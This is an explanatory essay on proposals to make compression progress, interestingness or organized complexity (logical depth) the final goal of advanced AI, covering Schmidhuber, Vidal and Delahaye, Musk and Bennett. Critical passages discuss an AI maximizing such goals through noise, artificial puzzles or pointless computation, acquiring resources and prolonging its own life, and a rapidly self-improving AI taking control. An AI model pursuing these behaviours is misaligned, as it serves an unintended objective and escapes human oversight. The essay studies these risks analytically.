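# Complexity, interestingness and compression progress as goals for advanced AI

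## What is being proposed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Some researchers and technologists have proposed complexity, interestingness and compression progress as goals for advanced artificial intelligence. They hope that an AI pursuing such a goal for its own sake would fill the universe with things worth having, or would at least preserve humanity because humanity is interesting. Critics reply that an AI could meet each criterion with worthless patterns, such as noise, puzzles made only to be solved, or long computations with no point, and that this would often be the easiest way to meet it. The measures used in this dispute come from computer science, but whether the things they measure have any value is a question for moral philosophy.

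The most precise proposal builds on the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist. His paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes, keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that record, and is rewarded in proportion to the number of bits each improvement saves. This saving is the agent's compression progress. His model example is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that shortens the description of many falling apples. Schmidhuber writes about learning machines and human psychology. The dispute is about the further step of making compression progress the ruling goal of an AI more capable than people.

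A second proposal comes from ethics. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye (2019) ask what moral principles any intelligent being could adopt, including intelligent machines and extraterrestrials. They answer that organized complexity has intrinsic value, which means it is valuable apart from its effects. Organized complexity is structure that takes a long computation or a long history to produce, and their examples are living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories. They derive three imperatives from this: to preserve such complexity, to increase it and to promote it recursively. They measure it by logical depth, which is roughly the computing time an object's shortest programs take to produce it.

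Elon Musk wants an AI to be as curious as possible. When he launched his AI company xAI, he said the safest kind of AI he could think of was one that tries to understand the universe. Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* reports his reason, which is that such an AI would find humanity more interesting than its absence. Musk uses "interesting" in its everyday sense, while Schmidhuber uses it in a technical sense, in which data are interesting to an observer for as long as that observer is still learning to compress them.

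The choice of goal matters because people may not be able to steer advanced AI indefinitely. In a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* gives in Chinese translation, Musk doubts that people could give orders to an AI thousands or a million times more intelligent than they are. He compares their likely position to that of chimpanzees whom humans leave alone in the forest. He also joked about this prospect, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'*.

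If an AI ends up acting on goals of its own, curiosity is a plausible one, because it helps with nearly every other goal. Schmidhuber argues that any intelligent system with aims for the future has reason to compress its past observations, since the regularities that explain the past usually help to predict what comes next. An AI might therefore come to share human curiosity without anyone planning it, and some people conclude that the future it brought about would be worth having even if nobody steered the AI. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, took a similar view in a 2013 argument with Elon Musk. According to Time's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Page held that machines surpassing people would simply be the next stage of evolution, and that a consciousness replicated in a machine would be just as valuable as a human one. Page's argument depends on consciousness,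 though, and whether a curious machine would be conscious is an open question.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who defend or attack these proposals tend to conflate three claims. The first is a prediction about what an AI with the proposed goal would make, such as laboratories and symphonies, or warehouses of scrambled data. The second is a value judgment that the result would be good. The third is an engineering claim that developers could give an AI this goal and no other.

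A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Someone might agree that an AI pursuing organized complexity would convert whole galaxies into machinery running long calculations, but see no value in that. Someone else might think a universe of endless discovery would be wonderful, but deny that anyone knows how to build an AI that would pursue it. The claims also require different evidence. Predicting what the AI would make is partly a mathematical problem, because it involves working out which arrangement of matter scores highest on the stated measure, but mathematics can't settle whether that arrangement is worth having.

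A programmer can write down Schmidhuber's reward in a few lines, since it only requires counting bits before and after an update. But developers train present-day AI systems by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the behaviour scores well, and a system that behaves curiously throughout training may be pursuing something else that happened to earn the same score. Musk predicts that a curious AI would favour humanity, but he takes for granted that developers can make an AI curious.

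### Final goals, instrumental goals and maximization

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Most people read a bus timetable to catch a bus and lose interest once they have the departure time, but a few enthusiasts read timetables for pleasure and keep reading. An observer would see no difference between the two kinds of reader for the first minute or two.

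Curiosity is especially easy to mistake for a final goal, because knowledge is useful to an agent with almost any final goal. An AI whose only aim was to make as much steel as possible would study geology, economics and very likely human beings, but it would stop studying each once further study no longer yielded more steel. That an AI explores and experiments is therefore weak evidence that it values discovery for its own sake, as the proposals require.

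In Schmidhuber's framework, curiosity is a means for the designer but an end for the agent. He grants that the real purpose of many cognitive systems is to solve problems set from outside. He defends a built-in curiosity reward on the grounds that, when outside rewards are rare and computing power is limited, an agent that already enjoys learning will not have to spend time finding out that learning is useful. Curiosity still works as an end inside the agent, because the reward arrives whether or not the knowledge turns out to be useful. Schmidhuber explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

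What an agent does with a final goal also depends on how hard it searches. Preferring A to B only requires ranking two given options, while maximizing means searching every option within reach, including those nobody has thought of, and taking the one that scores highest. A measure can rank familiar things sensibly and still give its highest score to something absurd. For example, most people would agree with a measure of complexity that ranked a rainforest above a car park, but this would tell them little about which of all the things that could be built from the rainforest's atoms would score highest. An *unforeseen maximum* is a way of scoring highest on a stated goal that the goal's author did not think of and would reject. Musk compares humanity only with its absence, but an AI that maximized interest would have to compare humanity with every possible replacement.

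### Kolmogorov complexity

The simplest mathematical measure of complexity shows how such a maximum arises. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string *x* and then halts. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language will run in another once someone adds a translator, which has the same length for every string, so the choice of language hardly matters for long strings.

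Suppose there are three strings of a million bits each. The first is all zeros. The second records a million tosses of a fair coin. The third is English prose stored at the usual eight bits per character, which makes 125,000 characters, or a little over 20,000 words. The figures below are rough.

| String of 1,000,000 bits | Length after ordinary file compression | Likely length of the shortest program |
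|---|---|---|
| All zeros | a little over 1,000 bits | about 100 bits |
| English text | 350,000 to 400,000 bits | perhaps 100,000 to 250,000 bits |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The Python instruction `print("0"*10**6)` produces the million zeros in sixteen characters, or 128 bits. English compresses well because letters, words and phrases recur and because context makes the next word partly predictable. But it can only be compressed so far, because an author keeps making choices that a reader could not have predicted.

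A counting argument shows why the coin flips do not compress. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, about one in a million, has a description that saves more than twenty bits. A sequence of coin flips is almost certainly not among them, and its shortest program is essentially an instruction to print the sequence, together with the sequence itself. Any string can be printed this way, so no string of this length can score appreciably higher than the coin flips.

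Kolmogorov complexity gives an exact example of the gap between preferring and maximizing. It is higher for the English text than for the zeros, which matches the preference of nearly any reader. But among all strings of a million bits, it is highest for noise, data with no pattern that any program could use to shorten its description. Even if English text of this length needs 250,000 bits, fewer than one string in 2^749,999 is as compressible as that, so a search for the highest score almost immediately leaves behind the strings that resemble books. The highest-scoring strings differ from one another in about half their bits, yet nobody would have a reason to prefer one of them to another.

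None of the three proposals makes this mistake directly. Vidal and Delahaye say explicitly that a larger number of bits is not what makes an object valuable. Schmidhuber treats a screen of white noise as just as boring as a dark room, because an agent can learn nothing more from either. Both replace plain description length with a subtler quantity, and much of the argument over their proposals is about whether maximizing that quantity would also produce something absurd.

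### Why nobody can compute it, and what compressors do

No program can calculate *K*(*x*) for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A programmer could then build a second program around it that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would need the original 10,000 bits, twenty bits for the number one million, and a few lines of instructions, perhaps 11,000 bits in total. It would then be an 11,000-bit description of a string whose shortest description exceeds a million bits, which is a contradiction. A longer original program would lead to the same contradiction at a higher threshold, because doubling the threshold adds only about one bit to the second program.

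Trying every short program to see which ones produce the string fails for a related reason. Some programs run forever, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that are merely slow. Finding a program that produces a string proves that the string's complexity is no higher than the program's length, but for almost all strings it is impossible to prove that no shorter program exists.

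Practical compressors give only such upper limits, because they detect only a few kinds of regularity. Zip programs replace a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence and give frequent symbols shorter codes than rare ones. Stronger compressors contain a predictor, which assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. A symbol that had probability *p* then takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Any system that predicts text well, such as a large language model, can serve as a compressor in this way, although a fair measure of the compressed size must include the length of the predictor.

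Schmidhuber's agents use this kind of limited, improvable compressor, often a neural network, and he defines beauty and interestingness relative to the compressor the observer has at the time. His theory depends on the compressor being limited. An agent that already had the shortest program for its observations could not compress them any further, so it could get no more reward from them.

Pseudorandom data show how far a practical compressor can fall short. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long string that looks like noise to anyone without the key. With a 256-bit key, a standard cipher can produce a million bits in which no known test finds a pattern and which no file compressor can shorten. Yet their Kolmogorov complexity is low, since the cipher's program and the key together take only about 10,000 bits. Anyone with the key can quickly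 compress the million bits to that length, but the only known way to find the pattern without it is, in effect, to try the possible keys, of which there are about 10^77. Nobody has proved that such generators are secure, and cryptographers rely on long experience of failed attacks. If the generators are secure, then for any observer with realistic computing power, having or lacking 256 bits can determine whether the same data look like a simple pattern or noise.

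### How the proposals developed

Schmidhuber dates his first curious systems to 1990, when he rewarded an agent for the errors of its own predictor. Noise stays unpredictable, so an agent can keep earning that reward from it indefinitely. In 1991 he rewarded improvements in the predictor instead, an idea he later restated in terms of compression. He presented it on 3 October 2009 at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on machine intelligence beyond the human level. A blogger covering the talk live for The New Atlantis (2009) found the claim thought-provoking but suspected that finding the essence behind things was only one part of intelligence, and asked where the compression was in a drip painting by Jackson Pollock.

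Vidal and Delahaye published their chapter on organized complexity in 2019. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company's website gave its goal as understanding the true nature of the universe. He returned to the theme in the first episode of Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*, which was scheduled to premiere on 20 October 2026 (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). In the version that 钛媒体 published, he calls truth-seeking and curiosity the most important foundations for a safe AI, and predicts that a curious AI would foster humanity to see what becomes of it. In an interview released on 1 December 2026, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translates, he recalls a suggestion from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico that an AI should maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, and calls it a good idea. Unlike curiosity, that goal refers to people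 directly and does not depend on whether they are interesting.

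## The case for rewarding an AI for compression progress

A baby that is neither hungry nor cold still moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to find out what happens. It soon loses interest both in what it already understands and in what it cannot understand at all. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) models an artificial agent on this behaviour. He argues that one quantity, compression progress, accounts for the baby's play as well as for physics, painting, music and jokes.

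### How the reward works

Schmidhuber divides the agent's life into time steps numbered from 1 to *T*, the step at which it dies. At each step the agent receives an input, performs an action and may receive a reward. Its history up to step *t*, written *h*(≤*t*), is the complete record of all three. A compressor looks for shorter ways to encode this record, and a separate controller chooses the actions. The controller's intrinsic reward, which comes from inside the agent and not from its surroundings, is

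*r*(*t*+1) = *C*(*p*(*t*), *h*(≤*t*+1)) − *C*(*p*(*t*+1), *h*(≤*t*+1)).

Here *p*(*t*) is the agent's compressor at step *t*, and *p*(*t*+1) is its compressor one step later, after some learning. *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits needed to store the history *h* with the compressor *p*. This number includes the length of the compressor itself and a correction for every prediction it got wrong.

Both terms in the formula must refer to the same history, because otherwise new data could hide the agent's progress. Suppose an agent's compressed record takes up 10,000 bits, a new observation adds 100, and the agent then learns something that saves 50. Comparing the record's size before and after the step would show a rise from 10,000 to 10,050 bits, as if the agent had got worse at compression. The formula instead tests both compressors on the record that includes the new observation. The old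 compressor needs 10,100 bits and the new one needs 10,050, so the reward is 50.

A fuller example is a sequence of 1,000 bits, one for each number from 0 to 999. A bit is 1 if its number, written in binary, contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The sequence begins 0110100110010110. Exactly half of its bits are ones, so a compressor that only counts ones and zeros needs all 1,000 bits to store it. If the rule takes 60 bits to state, an agent that discovers it receives a reward of 940. The agent gets no reward for looking at the sequence again, because the old and new compressors now both need 60 bits. It gets practically none for the next thousand bits either, since it can already predict them.

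The agent might also find the rule in stages. It could first notice that the bits come in opposite pairs, 01 or 10, which would let it compress the data to perhaps 520 bits and earn a reward of 480. Finding the full rule would then earn the remaining 460, so the total reward would be the same as for finding the rule all at once.

An AI rewarded for compression progress never earns any reward from a thousand coin flips. A large neural network could memorize the flips and reproduce them without error, which would look like learning if we measured only its error rate. But the network would have to store about a thousand extra bits, and *C* includes the length of the compressor, so memorizing the flips saves nothing overall.

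Schmidhuber also gives a version of *C* that adds the logarithm of the compressor's running time to its length. Halving the running time then counts as much as saving one bit, so a program of the same length that ran a thousand times faster would earn about ten bits. This version rewards the agent for learning to calculate faster as well as for finding shorter descriptions.

### Why progress differs from surprise

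The 1990 system rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. Schmidhuber later called this assumption optimistic. The table compares the two rewards, counting one bit of error for each bit the agent cannot predict.

| A thousand bits of | Reward for prediction error | Reward for compression progress |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar darkness | 0 | 0 |
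| The patterned sequence, as the agent finds its rule | 1,000 | 940 |
| The same sequence afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips, on every occasion | 1,000 | 0 |

The two rewards hardly differ while the agent is learning something. They differ more on noise and on patterns too hard for the agent's predictor, because its errors there stay high and its predictions don't improve.

An agent has to choose its actions before it knows what it will learn from them, and Schmidhuber uses a world of red and blue boxes to show that it can. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds a generator of white noise. If there are fifty red boxes and each pattern offers 940 bits of compression progress, an agent seeking progress can collect 47,000 bits with the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. It can learn this policy from the first few boxes, without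 having seen the patterns in the rest. An agent seeking prediction error would have no reason to leave the first blue box it opened.

The opposite goal, minimizing prediction errors, also fails because it rewards an agent for avoiding anything it can't predict. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have proposed that agents act to reduce their prediction errors, and they acknowledge the objection that such an agent should retire to a dark room and cover its ears. Schmidhuber replies that his own agent would leave the room once it had learned to predict the darkness, because its reward there would have fallen to zero.

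When the rewards are added up over the agent's lifetime, the intermediate storage sizes cancel. Apart from the length of the initial compressor, the total equals the sum of the bits each observation took to store when it arrived, minus the bits needed to store the whole history at the end. The agent gains nothing from noise, which takes many bits both times, or from darkness, which takes few both times. It gains only from data that look complicated on arrival and turn out to be simple. It also cannot gain by forgetting a lesson and learning it again, because forgetting subtracts as many bits from the total as relearning adds.

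That protection holds only if the agent tests each compressor on its entire history, which takes longer as the history grows. The systems Schmidhuber built used recent data instead, and he notes that worse compression of older data may then go unnoticed. Such an agent could be rewarded again for relearning something it had forgotten.

### Experiments with agents that seek progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber gave an agent a second neural network that learned to predict how much the first would change. When the agent watched noise, each random input pushed the first network's parameters in a different direction, and over time these small changes cancelled out. The second network learned to predict no lasting change from noise, so the agent no longer had a reason to watch it. A 1995 version measured progress by how much each observation shifted the agent's probabilities for what would happen next.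 In both cases the curious agents explored better than agents that acted at random.

Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber developed a more ambitious system with two competing modules, which he called the left brain and the right brain. Each could write a small program as an experiment and bet on its outcome, and the other could decline the bet or accept it by predicting a different result. If the bet was accepted, the system ran the program and the loser's stake went to the winner. Betting on a fair coin brought no gain on average, and a module would lose by betting against a result it could already predict. A module therefore gained most from experiments whose results it could predict and the other could not. According to Schmidhuber, the system developed increasingly complex skills in several stages, reusing simple ones to build harder ones. His experiments also showed that curiosity could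 speed up the collection of external rewards.

Oudeyer and colleagues, who study robots that learn as children do, applied the idea to a robot in 2007. Their method divides the robot's possible situations into regions and directs the robot towards those where its predictions are improving fastest, so it avoids situations that are too predictable or too unpredictable. Schmidhuber objects that the robot looks only one step ahead. It would choose a little learning now over much more learning that required some preparation, whereas a scientist may spend years building an instrument before learning anything from it.

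Oudeyer and colleagues objected that the 1991 system compared the predictor just before and just after a single experience, so chance could distort the result. Schmidhuber answers that the system was designed for this problem, since random changes cancel in the long run. But that can take a very large number of observations. If an agent guesses coin flips and estimates its error rate from 100 of them, the estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points. The agent could not distinguish a real improvement of one point from such fluctuations, and noise would often appear to be getting easier to predict. It would need about 10,000 observations before learning and another 10,000 after it just to bring the random variation in the difference down to about the size of the improvement.

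This helps explain why researchers were still working on the problem more than three decades later. They call it the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random images and holds the attention of an agent that seeks novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes reliable exploration despite such distractions as an open problem and proposes a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. The method rewards the agent for learning progress, because an agent makes no such progress by watching events it cannot learn to predict. It was inspired by a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore.

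These experiments support the claim that rewarding progress can steer an agent away from noise, at least on a small scale. Schmidhuber wrote in 2010 that his systems had had only a few hours of very simple experience in limited artificial worlds. In the noisy-TV problem, the distraction is already part of the agent's surroundings, so the agent only has to choose between watching it and doing something else. An AI able to rearrange matter on a large scale could instead construct its own sources of learning progress. The left and right brains did invent their own experiments, but those were small programs, and the system could not search for the most rewarding one possible. Success in such settings is therefore poor evidence about what a far more powerful AI would build if it maximized the same reward.

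### Science, art, music and humour

An agent can make compression progress in two ways. It can find a shorter description of data it already has, or act to obtain new data and then learn to compress them. Schmidhuber regards science as a systematic combination of the two. Newton's law of gravity left some observations unexplained, and Einstein's general relativity then accounted for many of these compactly. In his view, physicists design new experiments because they expect to find further laws that will compress the data more. An agent whose actions include internal calculations could make similar progress without observing the outside world, as pure mathematicians do.

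Schmidhuber's account of art separates beauty from interest. Data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, even if the observer has nothing left to learn from them and no longer finds them interesting. Someone who has seen many faces can store a new one as a small set of differences from a typical face, so a face close to the typical one will seem beautiful, though it may soon become boring. On this account, an artist looks for patterns that observers do not know yet but can learn, often by combining familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts would separately. He thinks art differs from science mainly because scientists state the regularity they have found, while someone looking at a painting may feel the compression progress without being able to say what became simpler.

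Schmidhuber's web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* illustrates this with his drawing of a female figure, in which every line is an arc of a circle. A simple rule fixes each circle's position and size, so a very short program can produce the whole picture. Many viewers notice that the curves fit together before they can say why. Schmidhuber reports that finding a satisfactory arrangement took him thousands of frustrating attempts.

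Music works the same way. A listener gains nothing from a song just played ten times in a row, and little from one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange. The most rewarding song contains something new but is familiar enough for the listener to grasp quickly. Which song that is depends on what the listener already knows, so Schmidhuber rejects earlier attempts to find an ideal ratio of order to complexity for everybody. He also uses this dependence on prior knowledge to explain why people who have studied Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who have not.

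Schmidhuber's example of humour is the statement that four big Fs drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so at first it takes extra bits to store. A moment later the reader sees how it fits, and it takes fewer. Schmidhuber equates the fun with this sudden reduction. A random ending would be equally unexpected but not funny, because the reader would have nothing to discover in it. He suggests that the same kind of reward made him grin at his reflection while he was learning to juggle.

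The formula fits an impressive range of activities, but most of these explanations came after the fact. Nobody has measured how many bits a joke saves in a reader's brain, and it is easy to assume that anything people enjoy contains a pattern they have just learned. Schmidhuber recognized that the theory needed testing and proposed asking people to rate their enjoyment while they learned to predict sequences of events, to see whether it peaked when their predictions were improving fastest. The finding by Ten and colleagues fits the theory, although people may monitor their progress without valuing it for its own sake.

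The explanation of art has a more specific weakness. The blogger who covered the 2009 talk for The New Atlantis pointed out that people admire a painting, not the simple equations that might lie behind it. Schmidhuber can answer that the reward comes from looking and learning, not from the finished equation. He would find it harder to explain why someone would play a favourite record every week for thirty years. He allows that people also call a song beautiful because it reminds them of a first kiss, but he sets such pleasures aside as external rewards, like a hot bath on a cold day. An AI that valued only compression progress would have no reason to care about these pleasures, except as something to study.

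The computer scientist Moshe Looks raises a different problem in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. He cites evidence that people value a reward *t* units of time away at roughly 1/(1+*t*) of its full worth, which leads them to take early rewards even when waiting would bring more in total. A viewer with such preferences would not look at things in the order that yields the most compression progress. Looks suggests that the art people find most satisfying is made so that they cannot use up its discoveries too quickly. If he is right, compression progress is only one part of human enjoyment, and an AI that maximized it would differ from people even in its approach to art.

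### What Schmidhuber claimed for it as a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of AI and questioned Schmidhuber after the 2009 talk, has summarized it as a proposal that compression progress is the best and most moral goal for an AI. The live account in The New Atlantis doesn't include that claim. It describes a talk about human intelligence, in which Schmidhuber used the example of a robot in a dark room and praised a caricaturist who could capture Barack Obama's face in five lines. The account is not a transcript, so Schmidhuber may have said something closer to Yudkowsky's version, but he makes a more modest case in his papers.

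In *Artificial Scientists & Artists Based on the Formal Theory of Creativity* (2010), Schmidhuber sets out to explain why it is good to give robots a bias towards finding regularities. His longer paper of the same year shows that by "good" he means useful, because an agent can often combine what it learned out of curiosity into a way of reaching external rewards. He therefore recommends building the bias into artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle any kind of task), but adds that it is always possible to design an environment in which a curious agent does worse. His argument is that curiosity is useful in a reasonably benign world, and it leaves open whether what a curious agent makes has intrinsic value.

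The papers contain material for a stronger argument. They imply that an AI seeking compression progress would not settle for darkness, noise or endless repetition, and that what it finds interesting would change as it learns. Schmidhuber contrasts this with EURISKO, an early discovery program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose fixed measure of interestingness became less appropriate as the program created new concepts. Finally, nobody would have to list everything people value, because science and art would follow from a single formula. Schmidhuber predicts that some AIs built on this principle will become "scientists, artists, or comedians".

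The weak point in this argument is that science and art may yield a great deal of compression progress without being the richest source of it. Looks reports an objection that an agent could get as much compression progress as it liked from artificial puzzles of no interest to people. The prediction that the AI would devote itself to science and art needs a reason why nothing else would yield more, and the examples of physicists and composers do not give one.

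Schmidhuber normally adds the intrinsic reward for compression progress to an external reward, so that the agent also has a task to perform. If compression progress were its only final goal, the agent would maximize the expected sum of that progress until death, which he notes gives it a reason to prolong its life. It would also have a reason to acquire more sensors and storage. He estimates that a human brain could record about 100,000 bits per second for three billion seconds, or 3 × 10^14 bits in a lifetime. If an agent can always store an observation uncompressed, no observation can yield more bits of progress than it contains, so by this estimate a human could make at most 3 × 10^14 bits of progress in a lifetime. A machine could raise its own limit by observing more and living longer.

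### Friendly AI and the complexity of the universe

In the interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber says that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argues that once somebody publishes a practical design for a self-improving AI that accepts any goal, users will give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physical laws and the available resources will then determine which AIs multiply. He concludes that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good, since only survivors promote their values.

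The last step goes too far, because competition may determine which values are common in the future, but a value can spread without being worth having, as people recognize when a brutal regime wins a war. Readers of the interview also questioned the earlier steps. One replied that anyone who found such a design should not publish it. Another pointed out that Schmidhuber thinks an AI could well go from human-level intelligence or less to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days in the coming decades. An AI that improved so quickly might take control before it had any competitors, and then its goal would matter more than its success in competition.

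His argument does not support compression progress as a final goal in any case. Curiosity would help an AI compete when it led to useful knowledge, but an AI that kept studying beautiful but useless regularities would fall behind one that stopped. If goals last only when they help an AI survive, the AIs most likely to survive are those that treat curiosity as a means.

Schmidhuber expects curious agents to learn more and more complex behaviours, because each new skill becomes material for the next. Yet he also thinks the universe as a whole may be simple, since he sees no evidence that a computer program couldn't generate its entire history. If a short program can do this, the history's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it, will stay low however many species, cities and laboratories appear. A longer history needs only a few more bits to specify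 when the program should stop. Schmidhuber compares this to the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical test although a very short program produces them all. In such a universe, the growth of complexity from bare matter to living things could be a growth in the amount of computation needed to get from the shortest description to the result, but not in the length of that description.

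## The case for organized complexity as good in itself

Vidal and Delahaye value a symphony, a species or a scientific theory for the long series of non-trivial steps that produced it. They measure this by logical depth, a concept they take from the IBM physicist Charles Bennett.

Schmidhuber's agent earns its reward by finding shorter descriptions, whereas Vidal and Delahaye value nearly the reverse, the output a computer produces by running a short description. A shortest program has no regularities left that could be used to shorten it, so it looks random and has hardly any depth. An agent that replaced a library with the shortest program that reproduces it could still rebuild every page, but the building would no longer contain much organized complexity.

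### Simple laws and rich results

Philosophers admired the combination of simple causes and rich effects long before anyone could define it. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, Leibniz observes that however someone scatters points on a sheet of paper, a formula exists for a line that passes through all of them in order. Any possible world would therefore follow some rule, but when a rule is extremely complex, whatever follows it passes for random, which is close to the modern definition of noise. Leibniz concludes that God chose the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena", as translated in *Principles of Metaphysical Certainty* (2025). The lecture notes *Leibniz* explain this pairing through his comparison of God to an architect who wants a building that is easy to construct but also complete.

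The American philosopher Robert Nozick took up a related idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), which holds that things are valuable to the extent that they unify diverse material. Reason's *Explaining Nozick* (1982) refers to this as the book's "notion of value as degree of organic unity." A sequence of a million zeros would have little value of this kind because it lacks diversity, as would a million coin flips because they lack unity.

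Logical depth quantifies part of this tradition's idea but also changes it. A microscopic fossil can be very deep if it is evidence of a long evolution, even though it lacks the great many phenomena that Leibniz's richest world must contain. Depth also doesn't guarantee the unity Nozick requires, because the parts of a long computation's result may not belong together.

### Why energy and information fail as measures

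Vidal and Delahaye want a measure that rises during biological and technological evolution and applies to a bacterium, a city and a sonata. They first consider the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's measure of complexity, which is the rate at which energy flows through a system divided by the system's mass. By this measure, a finished painting would have zero complexity because no energy flows through it. Energy also has no fixed relation to computation, since engineers have doubled the number of computations per unit of energy about every eighteen months since the 1960s. In the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules, complex structures develop although energy plays no role.

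Ecologists sometimes use another measure, emergy, which is the solar energy that went into making a thing. Like logical depth, it depends on how the thing came about, but an aluminium ingot scores high because it takes a lot of energy to produce, even though it isn't particularly complex. Free energy, the energy available to do work, has a similar problem. Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* that a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body.

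Kolmogorov complexity fails as a measure of organized complexity because it is highest for noise, and Bennett shows that this is also a problem in biology. Part of the information in a genome records what he calls frozen accidents, evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone the other way. A genome's Kolmogorov complexity therefore reflects how much chance went into it rather than how well organized the organism is.

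Bennett also rejects a more promising measure of organization, the number of bits saved by describing two distant parts of an object together instead of separately. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal would score high because both contain the same genome, with the same accidental features. But so would two handfuls of powder from a pane of glass smashed with a hammer, because the broken surfaces fit one another atom by atom. Bennett thinks no measure of organization should rise so quickly through such a trivial process.

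### Logical depth

*Universal Ethics* defines the logical depth of a string as the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a loop prints them almost immediately, and a million coin flips are shallow because their shortest program only has to copy them out. A string is deep if computing it from a short description takes a long time. Vidal and Delahaye offer logical depth as a first approximation to organized complexity, and give as examples the prime numbers, a piece of music stored as bits and the first million digits of π.

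The example of π is doubtful. Bennett says only that the second million digits might be deep, and that nobody has proved it. Mathematicians have found very fast methods for calculating π, and a laptop now computes the first million digits in about a second. If a program only slightly longer than the shortest one can do this, it seems wrong to count the shortest program's extra running time as depth in the digits.

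Bennett's own definition deals with this problem. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for 10^15 steps, while another has 1,003 bits and runs for a million steps. The simple definition gives the string a depth of 10^15. But if someone produced programs by tossing a coin for each bit, the faster program would turn up one-eighth as often as the slower one, which is too often to conclude that the string must have come from the long computation. The simple definition also makes depth depend on the programming language. In another language, the faster program could be the shorter one, and the depth of the same string would fall by a factor of a billion.

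Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, trace the standard definition to Bennett's 1988 paper. In their notation it is

depth_*b*(*x*) = the smallest running time of any program *p* that outputs *x* and satisfies |*p*| ≤ *K*(*p*) + *b*.

Here |*p*| is the length of the program and *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *p*. The condition means that *p* can't be compressed by more than *b* bits. It admits programs slightly longer than the shortest one for *x*, but excludes a program that contains a copy of a deep string, because a much shorter program could compute that string. In the example above, any *b* of more than a few bits brings the depth down to a million steps.

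The number *b* measures the strength of the evidence that an object has a long history. In a closely related version of the definition, Bennett imagines monkeys typing programs at random. An object is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if fewer than one in 2^*b* of the monkeys' programs that produce the object do so within *t* steps. For *b* = 20, the threshold is about one in a million. He compares this to a statistical test, in which a scientist rejects the hypothesis that the object arose quickly, since a quick origin would require too great a coincidence.

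Bennett's definition makes depth more stable, but the choice of *b* can still matter a great deal. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for some sequence of longer and longer strings, raising *b* by one bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. Two AIs that measured value by depth, one with *b* = 20 and the other with *b* = 21, could therefore disagree about which objects to save. Vidal and Delahaye use the simple definition and propose no value for *b*.

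### The slow growth law

Bennett's definition also let him prove what he calls the slow growth law. As he states it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability.

To see why the first part holds, suppose a 10,000-bit program that nobody could shorten much produces *x* in a million steps, and a 200-bit procedure then turns *x* into *y* in another million. Together they form a program that produces *y* in about two million steps. Since the first 10,000 bits contain almost no redundancy, nobody could shorten the whole program by much more than 200 bits. So *y* is also shallow, provided *b* is slightly larger than 200.

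A process that tosses coins could produce a deep object by luck. The tosses would then be part of a fast program for that object, and by definition every fast program for a deep object can be compressed by more than *b* bits. If the rest of the program can't be compressed, the tosses must be compressible by about that much, and only about one sequence of tosses in 2^*b* is.

Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. Turning into a culture of bacteria would lower the solution's free energy, so ordinary thermodynamics allows it, but the slow growth law makes it extremely improbable that this would happen quickly. Adding a single bacterium makes the flask much deeper at once. The bacterium's billions of descendants add little depth, because copying is quick.

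Vidal and Delahaye conclude that scientists could have refuted spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things arise from dead matter within days, without experiments. This goes too far, because the law limits what a fast process can make from shallow materials. Researchers tested the belief on broths of meat or plants, which were already deep because they came from living things. To rule out bacteria arising quickly from broth, one would have to show that they are deep *relative to* the broth, meaning that every near-shortest program for computing them from the broth runs slowly.

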